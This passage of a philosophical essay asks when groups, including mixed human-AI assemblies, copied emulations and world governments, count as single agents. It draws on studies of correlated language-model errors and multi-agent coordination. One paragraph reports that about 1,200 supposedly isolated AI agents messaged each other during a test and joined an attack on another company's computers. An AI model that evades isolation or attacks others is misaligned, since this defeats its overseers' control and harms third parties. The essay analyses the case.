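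*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that people and machines can together form a collective agent without a shared consciousness. Its three criteria are aligned goals, complementary functions, and stable interaction. These seem too easy to meet. A driver and her navigation app arguably satisfy all three, yet few people would call the pair a collective agent.

The philosopher David Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, accepts that AI agents can be members of a group and asks whether the group can still be blameworthy. To be blameworthy, a group needs some moral understanding, which many philosophers think current AI systems lack. A company has this understanding through its human members, and so can a mixed group. But Storrs-Fox argues that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the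 action, which requires people in the right positions. Suppose AI systems wrote the assembly's forecast, calculated the limit and revoked a town's permits before any delegate had looked at the case. The assembly would have acted, but on this view it might not be blameworthy.

The sixty human delegates may not be a group agent that could take the blame. Storrs-Fox compares them to the left-handed members of a university, who have no goals or actions of their own as a group. If AI agents took over all the right-handed members' jobs, the left-handed members still wouldn't become a group agent. Similarly, the sixty delegates may coordinate only through rules that count all hundred votes, in which case the mixed assembly is the only group agent.

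### Copies with identical motives

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explored what might happen if members could be copied at will. He was writing about emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. A superorganism, in his sense, is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. His argument runs roughly as follows:

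1. An emulation is software, so someone can save its state and make any number of copies.
2. Copies of one saved state start with the same motives. Testers can put them through staged situations and inspect their software until they know what those motives are.
3. Experience might change a copy's motives. If each copy works only briefly before a fresh copy of the saved state replaces it, such changes have no time to build up.
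4. Some emulations would accept deletion on these terms, because they care more about a shared aim than about themselves, or because they regard a copy's survival as their own.
5. A superorganism could therefore have any number of members with identical motives, who could act together without laws to hold them to their agreements.
6. Superorganisms would also be more productive. They could save a worker at her most alert and use copies of that state for every short task, or try a teaching method on thousands of copies and keep only the best.
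7. In a competitive market, emulations would multiply until their wages barely paid for the computers they ran on. Even a modest advantage would then let superorganisms displace the rest.

Shulman supports the fourth premise with a survey of philosophers. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He notes that the survey question concerns a person's later copies, not copies that exist alongside her. But the premise doesn't need many willing people, because one person could supply a whole workforce of copies.

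The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that agents with perfectly matching values can still coordinate poorly. The two agents who got stuck at 0, although both would have scored more at 1, are a small example. Hanson also observed that evolution and human organizations have achieved close agreement on values mainly at small scales. The parts of one brain share more values than the members of a species do, and a team shares more than a nation does.

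He also thinks constant resetting would have drawbacks. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. Shulman does allow a superorganism to save new states after a copy has learned something useful. But each new state would need testing again, and what two specialists had learned would still be in separate minds.

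Finally, Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains more efficiently. An emulation could agree before its creation to be ended when it can no longer pay to keep running, which would require no devotion to a larger whole. He concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but he sees no reason to expect this of a whole civilization. His reply doesn't refute most of Shulman's first three premises, but it seriously weakens the inference from identical motives to unified action.

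Some of the premises already hold for language models, the programs behind chatbots. A company can run thousands of copies of one model from the same saved file and shut any of them down without asking, so the fourth premise isn't needed. Testers can repeat a test as often as they like, though they learn only how the model behaves in the situations they thought to test.

The premise of identical motives applies less well to copies of a model, because a copy's goals depend heavily on its instructions. Two copies of one model, one working for a power company and the other for the assembly's inspectors, could argue for opposite limits. The market argument would also need changing, since companies, not the models, pay for the computers.

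### Eleven copies against ten people

If ten people who favour a strict limit admit an AI system that favours a loose one, the strict limit wins by ten votes to one. If the system's owner then runs eleven copies of it and each has a vote, the loose limit wins by eleven to ten, although nobody has changed their mind. In the emissions assembly, forty copies that vote the same way need the support of only 11 of the 60 people to outvote the other 49.

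Copying works here because majority voting treats all voters alike. Among people, fairness requires this anonymity. But an anonymous rule gives eleven copies as many votes as eleven people, so the assembly must decide what counts as one voter.

If the group counts votes by person, only people vote, and an AI system's views matter only through the people it advises. The owner of eleven copies of an AI system has one vote, like everyone else. This rule is simple as long as AI systems have no interests of their own. If some did, the rule would ignore those interests.

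If the assembly counts by lineage, all copies of one model share a vote. This stops an owner from gaining votes by copying, but it also means that ten people who each sent a copy of the same model to represent them, with different instructions, would have one vote between them. Lineages are also hard to identify. A company could retrain its copies slightly and call each one a new model. Conversely, models that seem unrelated can make nearly identical mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

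One could also look for a voting rule under which extra votes are useless. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, describes one. With two options, the rule adopts an option if every vote supports it and otherwise tosses a coin, even if the vote is 99 to 1. An owner gains nothing by adding copies, because either everyone already agrees with her or the coin decides anyway. With more than two options, the rule first draws two at random and then does the same. Conitzer proved that no rule can be more responsive to the votes if it treats all options alike and nobody ever gains by casting extra votes or staying away.

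Charging for extra votes allows a better rule. Suppose nobody values getting their preferred limit at more than $1,000, and each extra vote costs $10. A lottery could give each of two limits a 50% chance, then shift one percentage point from the trailing limit to the leading one for each vote of the lead. An extra vote raises a limit's chance by at most one point, which is worth at most $10 to the buyer, so buying it is never profitable. A limit that leads by 50 votes is certain to win. Liad Wagman and Conitzer proved in 2008 that, under the best rule of this kind for two options, the majority's chance of getting its way approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

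But a hundred owners who want the same limit could share the cost of an extra vote. A vote that costs $10 might be worth $1,000 to them together. Wagman and Conitzer found that a rule that also resists such coalitions follows the majority much less reliably. The charge would also have to rise with the stakes and exceed the cost of running a copy, which may be very low. For choices that depend on what people want, counting by person looks like the most practical of these methods.

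### A thousand copies, two judges

Votes can also pool information, and for this purpose the value of a copy depends on how closely its errors match those of the others. The correlation ρ is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Suppose *n* judges estimate last year's emissions. Their errors have the same variance σ², a measure of spread, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is:

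σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* judges with uncorrelated errors has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many such judges the *n* correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 copies have an error correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they are worth 1,000/500.5, or about two independent judges. Adding copies cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. If the copies see the same evidence and always respond to it identically, the correlation is 1 and they are worth a single judge. At a correlation of 0.5, the assembly's forty AI systems are also worth about two judges, although they hold 40% of the votes. Its sixty people would be worth about nine if their errors had a correlation of 0.1.

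Models from different companies can make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged for 1,000 pairs of sentences whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had given it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

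Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models was still worth only about two votes by a similar measure. When the goal was instead to reproduce the distribution of human opinions, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the task. They also found that smaller panels became more diverse and slightly more accurate when one or two of the most accurate models were replaced with weaker ones that made different mistakes.

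A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping data. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent judges, but it did better than any of its members. In contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. A vote among models with similar errors is probably most useful when no single model is far better than the rest.

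Progress alone may not make models more independent. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more alike their mistakes tended to be, even if the models came from different companies. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed.

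### When everyone asks the same model

AI systems that have no vote can still make group members' errors more alike. Suppose each of 101 people is right 60% of the time, and a language model is right 80% of the time. Each person adopts the model's answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise judges independently. Each person's accuracy rises to 66% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6), so everyone who checks her own record will correctly find that the model helps her. But the majority's accuracy drops from 98% to about 81%, because the model's mistakes spread through the group as Marta's did.

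The same mechanism can shut people out of jobs. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers' rankings were unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used one model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter of the applicants, and the other 75% would get none.

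People may not defer to models as readily as these calculations assume. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three companies' models on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because the paper defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction.

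Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The website's users moved toward the models' forecasts over the following months, but Spiro found no clear effect beyond what their general movement toward the truth would explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. The result is weak evidence about people who know less than the model they consult.

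### Ten agents and a hidden number

One game tests whether AI agents with a common goal can act as a unit. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that reason alike tend to fail because they all raise or lower their numbers at once and overshoot.

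In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had 600 groups of ten agents play this game. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also had a persona, including details such as an occupation and personality. In the remaining groups, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

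Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that members provide only jointly. If someone tosses two fair coins, neither coin alone reveals whether they match, but the two together do. One of the measures was:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round *t*, and Xₖ,ₜ is member *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's present error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each member's guess provides on its own.

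After a correction for statistical bias, the median of S was above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. Another test measured how well sets of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error. They did so reliably only when told to think about one another. Agents in this condition also differed most consistently in how much they contributed. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn an aggregate into an integrated collective.

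However, the integrated groups did not succeed significantly more often than the others. Riedl acknowledges that the main results come from a single task, and warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness. Synergy is also weak evidence of group agency, because members can depend on one another without forming a group with coherent beliefs and goals. The behavioural test would require changing the game further, such as by moving the target halfway through to see whether the group followed it.

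*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people who had played a version of the same game. The models were prompted to reason step by step. In half the games, players learned how far off their total was. The table shows the average number of rounds to a solution, with unsolved games counted as 15.

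| | 2–3 players, exact error | 2–3 players, direction only | 10–17 players, exact error | 10–17 players, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 |

The models did better than people in small groups that learned only the direction of their error, but people made much better use of exact figures. When a total was 20 too high, the human groups lowered it by about 15 on average, while the models lowered it by about 28 and ended up too low. In large groups with exact figures, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game and left the adjustments to others, which no model did. People also improved from game to game, while the models mostly did not.

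These results support Hanson's point that shared aims don't guarantee coordination. The agents all had the same goal, and most groups ran on a single model, yet they kept overshooting together. Mixing models didn't solve the problem. The evidence against Shulman is limited, though, because members of a superorganism could talk to one another and agree on roles. Maini and colleagues found that further training could make a model change its number less often, so the weakness may not last.

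### Discussion and consensus

Letting AI agents talk to each other doesn't necessarily improve their judgments. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner 2026) examined 1,980 discussions in groups of five agents, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. It used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who agree about the relevant considerations also agree about what to do. Discussion raised the agents' scores only slightly, and mainly on questions without deep ethical disagreement. The agents had about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Discussion moved their views further apart, whereas it brought people's views closer together. The index doesn't test for the three judges' problem, in which a majority's answers to connected questions are inconsistent.

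Groups can also lose facts during discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested groups of agents on moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the groups misjudged 19.2% of them. This doesn't show that groups are less accurate overall, because the test excluded cases the single model got wrong, which discussion might have corrected. On other issues, the groups' majority views usually matched the answer the underlying model gave without discussion, which suggests that discussion among copies adds few new opinions.

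A group may also fail to use the expertise it has. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams of models tended to average expert and non-expert views, even though identifying the experts wasn't the main difficulty. The averaging increased with team size and correlated with worse performance. It also made the teams harder for a hostile agent to mislead, so giving experts more influence might weaken that protection.

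A majority among agents can be temporary. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), one of three agents reads the others' reasoning and finds a mistake in its own, which changes the majority's answer. A group that acts on its first majority may commit to a judgment that its members are about to abandon. If it waits for a stable view, it needs a rule for when to stop.

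Results from groups of only AI agents may not apply to the emissions assembly. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) observes that most network research has studied either people or AI systems, and that it lacks a formal account of how mixed groups behave. The assembly's sixty people might supply the variety that its forty copies lack, or they might come to rely on the copies and lose that variety.

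### Coordination without coherent goals

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages during a test, and that many of them had joined an attack on another company's computers. Coordination on this scale doesn't prove that a group has coherent goals. Agents that run on the same model and receive similar instructions often act alike even without contact. An agent may also follow another's plan because it helps with its own task, as Baker scraped the paint for his pay without caring about the house. Agents can also share a goal and still coordinate badly, as the guessing game shows.

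An investigator could use the behavioural test to check whether such a group had a goal of its own. She could make a joint project stop helping some agents with their own tasks, and see whether they kept working on it. If the agents dropped the project as soon as their own tasks were finished, the better explanation would be that their many similar goals had briefly coincided. She could also offer the group the same options in different orders and see whether its preferences formed a cycle.

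## Whether a decision-maker for the whole world could be one agent

Agents whose goals merely coincide might still keep a whole world in order. According to Bostrom, all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. That ability isn't enough to make an agent. Drivers who all keep to the right have solved a coordination problem, but they have no collective view about where to go. Whether a singleton is an agent depends on where its beliefs and goals form and on what acts on them:

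| Kind of singleton | Where beliefs and goals form | What acts on them |
|---|---|---|
| World republic | Its parliament, courts and agencies | Officials, and citizens who obey the law |
| World dictatorship | The ruler's mind | Subordinates |
| Superintelligent machine | The machine | Whatever the machine controls |
| Convergence on the same values | Each member's mind | Each member separately |
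| Self-enforcing moral code | Each member's mind, under pressure from the others | Each member separately |

A world republic would resemble existing states, so it has the best chance of being a group agent. The impossibility theorems would constrain it no more than they constrain a committee, but its agenda would be much longer. If its parliament faced a minimally inconsistent set of twenty propositions, it would need more than 95% support for each judgment to guarantee consistency.

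Voters would also have less reason to inform themselves. If everyone else votes by coin toss, one more vote has about a 1 in 8,900 chance of breaking a tie in an electorate of 50 million, and about a 1 in 89,000 chance in an electorate of 5 billion. Somin (2017) argues in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that voter ignorance would be worse under a world government than it is in national democracies.

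Under a world dictatorship, there is clearly one agent, the dictator. List and Pettit's charge of redundancy then applies to the world as it did to the assembly under Marta.

A superintelligent machine could also be an agent without making the world one. Bostrom imagines a machine that the world's inhabitants hardly notice, because it only guarantees security or performs some other minimal task. Protecting people would not make them part of one agent, just as a gardener who keeps out slugs doesn't turn the garden into an agent. If the machine took its goals from the inhabitants, it would have a better claim to act for them all, but someone would still have to choose how much weight each person's utility gets in Harsanyi's sum.

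Convergence on the same values could mean only that every culture wants its own prosperity, which would leave them as much at odds as before. Suppose instead that they all rank outcomes for the world in the same way. This removes the obstacle that the two duellists faced. If two members have the same utility function *u*, and their weights a₁ and a₂ sum to 1, the group can adopt *u* as well, and its probability for each state *s* is a weighted average of theirs:

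p(s) = a₁ × p₁(s) + a₂ × p₂(s)

One set of probabilities and one set of utilities now fit the group without requiring a dictator. But the cultures would still need a procedure for pooling their probabilities and acting on the result. Without one, they could overshoot together, as the AI agents did in the guessing game.

### A code that prevents wars

A moral code can spread even if nobody likes it. Suppose that each person loses 3 units a year by following a code, and that followers refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't follow it. If a share *s* of the population follows the code, an outsider loses 10*s* units a year from their refusal. Outsiders are better off joining when 10*s* is greater than 3, so the code spreads to everyone once more than 30% have adopted it. The calculation doesn't depend on what the code requires, so a ban on war or a duty to wear uncomfortable clothes could spread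 in this way.

Universal obedience is therefore weak evidence of a shared goal, since chess players follow the same rules while wanting opposite results. Even a code that everybody welcomes may leave most choices open. Suppose that three countries obey a ban on war and rank emissions limits as Ines, Jonas and Karim do. Their majority preferences still form a cycle, and the ban doesn't resolve it, because it removes some options without ranking the rest.

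A code detailed enough to meet Bostrom's definition would have to cover emissions, epidemics and any other problem that arose, and somebody would have to revise it when the facts changed. If a council revised it, the council would form the world's goals, and the arrangement would look more like a government. Without revision, the code would fail the functional test the first time something unforeseen happened.

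### No rival to copy, flee to or fear

Bostrom's main worry is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too. Today, a badly run country may fall behind its competitors or be invaded. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and better-run societies give its reformers a model. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, cites the Soviet bloc as a system that foreign examples helped bring down.

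To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country has a 0.5% chance each year of adopting a ruinous economic system. Each year after that, there is a 1% chance that its own people will end the system and a further 5% chance that foreign pressure or example will. In the long run, the country spends 0.5 / (0.5 + 6), or about 8%, of its time under such systems. Without an outside world, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 33%. If the government also prevents all reform from within, a ruinous system will never end once adopted. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable in this way.

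Rivalry is also dangerous. If competition between states carried a 0.1% chance each year of a war that nobody survived, civilization would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Bostrom hopes that a singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful race to colonize space, and stop one state or small group from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, adds a stranger case for a singleton. Suppose that human minds can run as software, and that minds that hire specialized programs for arithmetic, language and even personal decisions outcompete those that do everything themselves. Eventually the economy might be full of complex, productive systems, none of them conscious. A country that taxed this outsourcing would fall behind countries that didn't, so only a singleton could keep the tax without losing to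 a rival. Bostrom argues only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will avoid this future, not that it will happen.

He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies inside itself, to replace some of the correction it would no longer get from outside. If one region's schools failed, it could copy another's, and unhappy residents could move. This would partly answer Somin's complaint that people under a world government could not "vote with their feet". But the regions could not test the laws that bound them all. Unlike a foreign rival, each region would also need the authority's permission to exist, so the authority could close any region whose success embarrassed it.

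The lack of outsiders also weakens one of the usual reasons to be coherent. No foreign trader could lead a singleton with cyclic preferences through a series of losing exchanges. The singleton could still waste resources by switching repeatedly among the same options, and its own officials could exploit the cycle. But no competitor would gain from the waste and replace it, so it might survive incoherence that would bankrupt a company.

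Disagreement would also be wider. If each of 200 countries independently had a 99% chance of approving a change, all 200 would approve it only about 13% of the time. If everyone were protected by a veto, even obvious mistakes would therefore be hard to correct.

### Inspectors with two loyalties

Shulman proposed that copied minds could enforce agreements between powers that distrust each other. Suppose two states want to ban a dangerous technology, and copies of a different emulated mind run each government. They could proceed as follows:

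1. Each state contributes copies to joint inspection teams.
2. A program with publicly readable code protects the inspectors from tampering, and all of them can examine the same sensor data.
3. The teams observe and test everyone in both states. Each inspector has an independent way to alert the world to a violation.
4. Inspectors may send only short, public messages, which makes it hard to hide secrets in code.
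5. Each inspector regularly returns to a saved state, so a country can admit the teams without fear that they will use what they learn to attack it.

Shulman suggests that more powers could join until the arrangement became a global singleton. It would meet Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton, but at first it would be a lasting treaty rather than one agent. Each side would keep its own goals, and the teams would judge only whether someone had broken the agreement. If prospectors found a valuable mineral that the treaty didn't mention, an observer could predict who would claim it only by knowing what each side wanted.

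The sides could go further and agree on a rule for every future choice. They might then pass the behavioural test for being one agent, especially if they had the same beliefs and maximized a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell's result implies that if the sides' beliefs differed, a contract attractive to both would have to shift the weights as evidence arrived.

Resetting the inspectors would protect secrets but limit learning. An inspector reset every evening to last year's state can't gain experience with this year's weapons. The sides could train a new version together, but each would have to trust the training. Copies also share blind spots. If one state cheated with the help of its own inspectors, only the other state's copies could expose it, and they might all overlook the same clue.

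Shulman notes that armies and police forces made up of identical copies could enforce either a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. Copying would make either order more durable.

### Is a world state inevitable?

Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argued that the system of separate states will eventually produce a world state. He guessed that this would take 100 to 200 years. His argument runs roughly like this:

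1. People and groups want recognition as well as physical security. They want others to treat them as subjects with rights.
2. States that have no common authority compete for better weapons, so war becomes more destructive.
3. Groups without recognition keep struggling for it. As destructive weapons spread, even weak groups can make refusal expensive for great powers.
4. States therefore come to respect one another's sovereignty, then to settle disputes peacefully, and then to defend one another against attack.
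5. A sovereign state can still withdraw its promise to defend others. Recognition is secure only when a world authority can enforce it.

Wendt allows for long setbacks, but he thinks every arrangement short of a world state is unstable. As evidence of a trend, he cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 states today.

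Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little is beyond human free will, except perhaps death. If people's choices can change political structures, a world state is possible but not inevitable. Wendt had anticipated this objection, arguing that people can choose among many routes to a world state and affect how quickly it forms, but not the final outcome. The P2P Foundation's *Panarchy Is What We Make Of It* proposes a global governance network instead of a world state.

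The objections to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable seem stronger than his case for it. The fall from 600,000 communities to 200 could end at ten states rather than one. Wendt concedes that fear of nuclear war may not be enough to unite states, because those that can deter an attack may prefer a standoff to giving up sovereignty. He relies on recognition to explain why they would still unite. But if any setback can count as temporary, it is hard to say what would refute the theory before a world state forms.

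Even if a world state formed, its monopoly on legitimate force would not by itself make it an agent. Wendt includes agency in his definition of a state and explains it partly by the members' shared belief that they are a "We". That belief may help them accept decisions they dislike, but it doesn't make the decisions consistent. The three judges in the contract case could all be devoted to their court and still reach majority judgments that contradict one another.

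Wendt's world state could keep national armies and have no single leader, as long as it could make binding decisions and enforce a common response to threats. He thinks a completed European Union, extended worldwide, could be a model. Whether such a state was one agent would depend on how it reached its decisions.

He also asks who could recognize a state with nobody outside it. He answers that its members could, and that it could define itself against its own violent past, as Germany does against the Nazi state. Recognition by members also fits Pettit's view that people identify group agents by interacting with them. A world state could make promises to its citizens and regions, and they could see whether it kept them.

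### Caplan on succession

Wendt expects an empire that denies its subjects equal recognition to break up eventually. The economist Bryan Caplan is less sure. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he argues that the governments that killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants. If a regime could do this reliably, its subjects might stop demanding the recognition on which Wendt's argument depends.

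Past regimes did not stay totalitarian for long. In extracts from the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that Hitler's Reich fell to foreign armies after less than thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China became less oppressive after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether this was inherent or a lucky accident. In his view, a totalitarian regime lasts only if it controls succession, but it can't isolate its future leaders from freer countries without falling dangerously behind those countries. A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no freer countries.

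Succession matters because the risk to a regime accumulates each time a ruler is replaced. Suppose a new ruler takes over every 20 years, with a 10% chance each time that the successor dismantles the system. The regime then has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 successions, or 1,000 years. To have an even chance, it must reduce the risk at each succession to about 1.4%. Caplan therefore thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. In another post on Econlib, he suggests that a regime might defend itself with genetic testing, since political orientation has a significant genetic component. A ruler who could be restored from a saved copy would avoid the problem by not needing a successor.

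Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). He admitted that the figure involved guesswork, and warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes might become the reason for creating a world government. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses the obstacles to such a regime, which would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

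Herb Kahler, commenting on Caplan's 2005 post, argued that a would-be despot in a world federation would lack a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers. This is a reasonable point about how despots rise, but it is little help once a despot has taken control.

A regime that solved its succession problem would have more stable goals than earlier dictatorships, and in that respect it would be more like one agent. But its representations of the world might still be poor, because frightened subjects would hide what they know and there would be no foreign press to report it. It could pursue the same aim for centuries while being badly mistaken about the world.

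### Does humanity act as one agent now?

Humanity has no singleton, meaning a single authority that can prevent every threat to its own supremacy. In *Global State Formation in the 21st Century*, Shaw (2015) sees the beginnings of a global state in the US-led alliance of Western states and the international institutions that the West largely dominates, though he calls this development highly contradictory. Even if he is right about the institutions, they may not share one set of beliefs and goals.

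Governments have joint scientific assessments of the climate and a treaty with a temperature target, so humanity has something like a representation and a goal. But under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own emissions target, and nobody can issue binding permits for the world. The link from the goal to action is too weak for humanity to pass the functional test.

The behavioural test gives a similar result. States spend heavily on weapons to deter one another, whereas a single decision-maker would have no reason to arm against itself. An observer who knew each state's fears and ambitions would predict this spending much better than one who attributed a single goal to humanity. There is also no sign that humanity as a whole has the commitment to rational unity that Rovane describes.

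Wendt suggests that intentionality in the world system may grow by degrees. Efforts to protect the ozone layer give this idea some support. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, and tightened the schedule as evidence of damage grew. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were unexpectedly rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The governments shared a goal and responded to new evidence. But they have no common procedure for weighing the ozone layer against hunger or war, so at most they act as one agent on a single subject.
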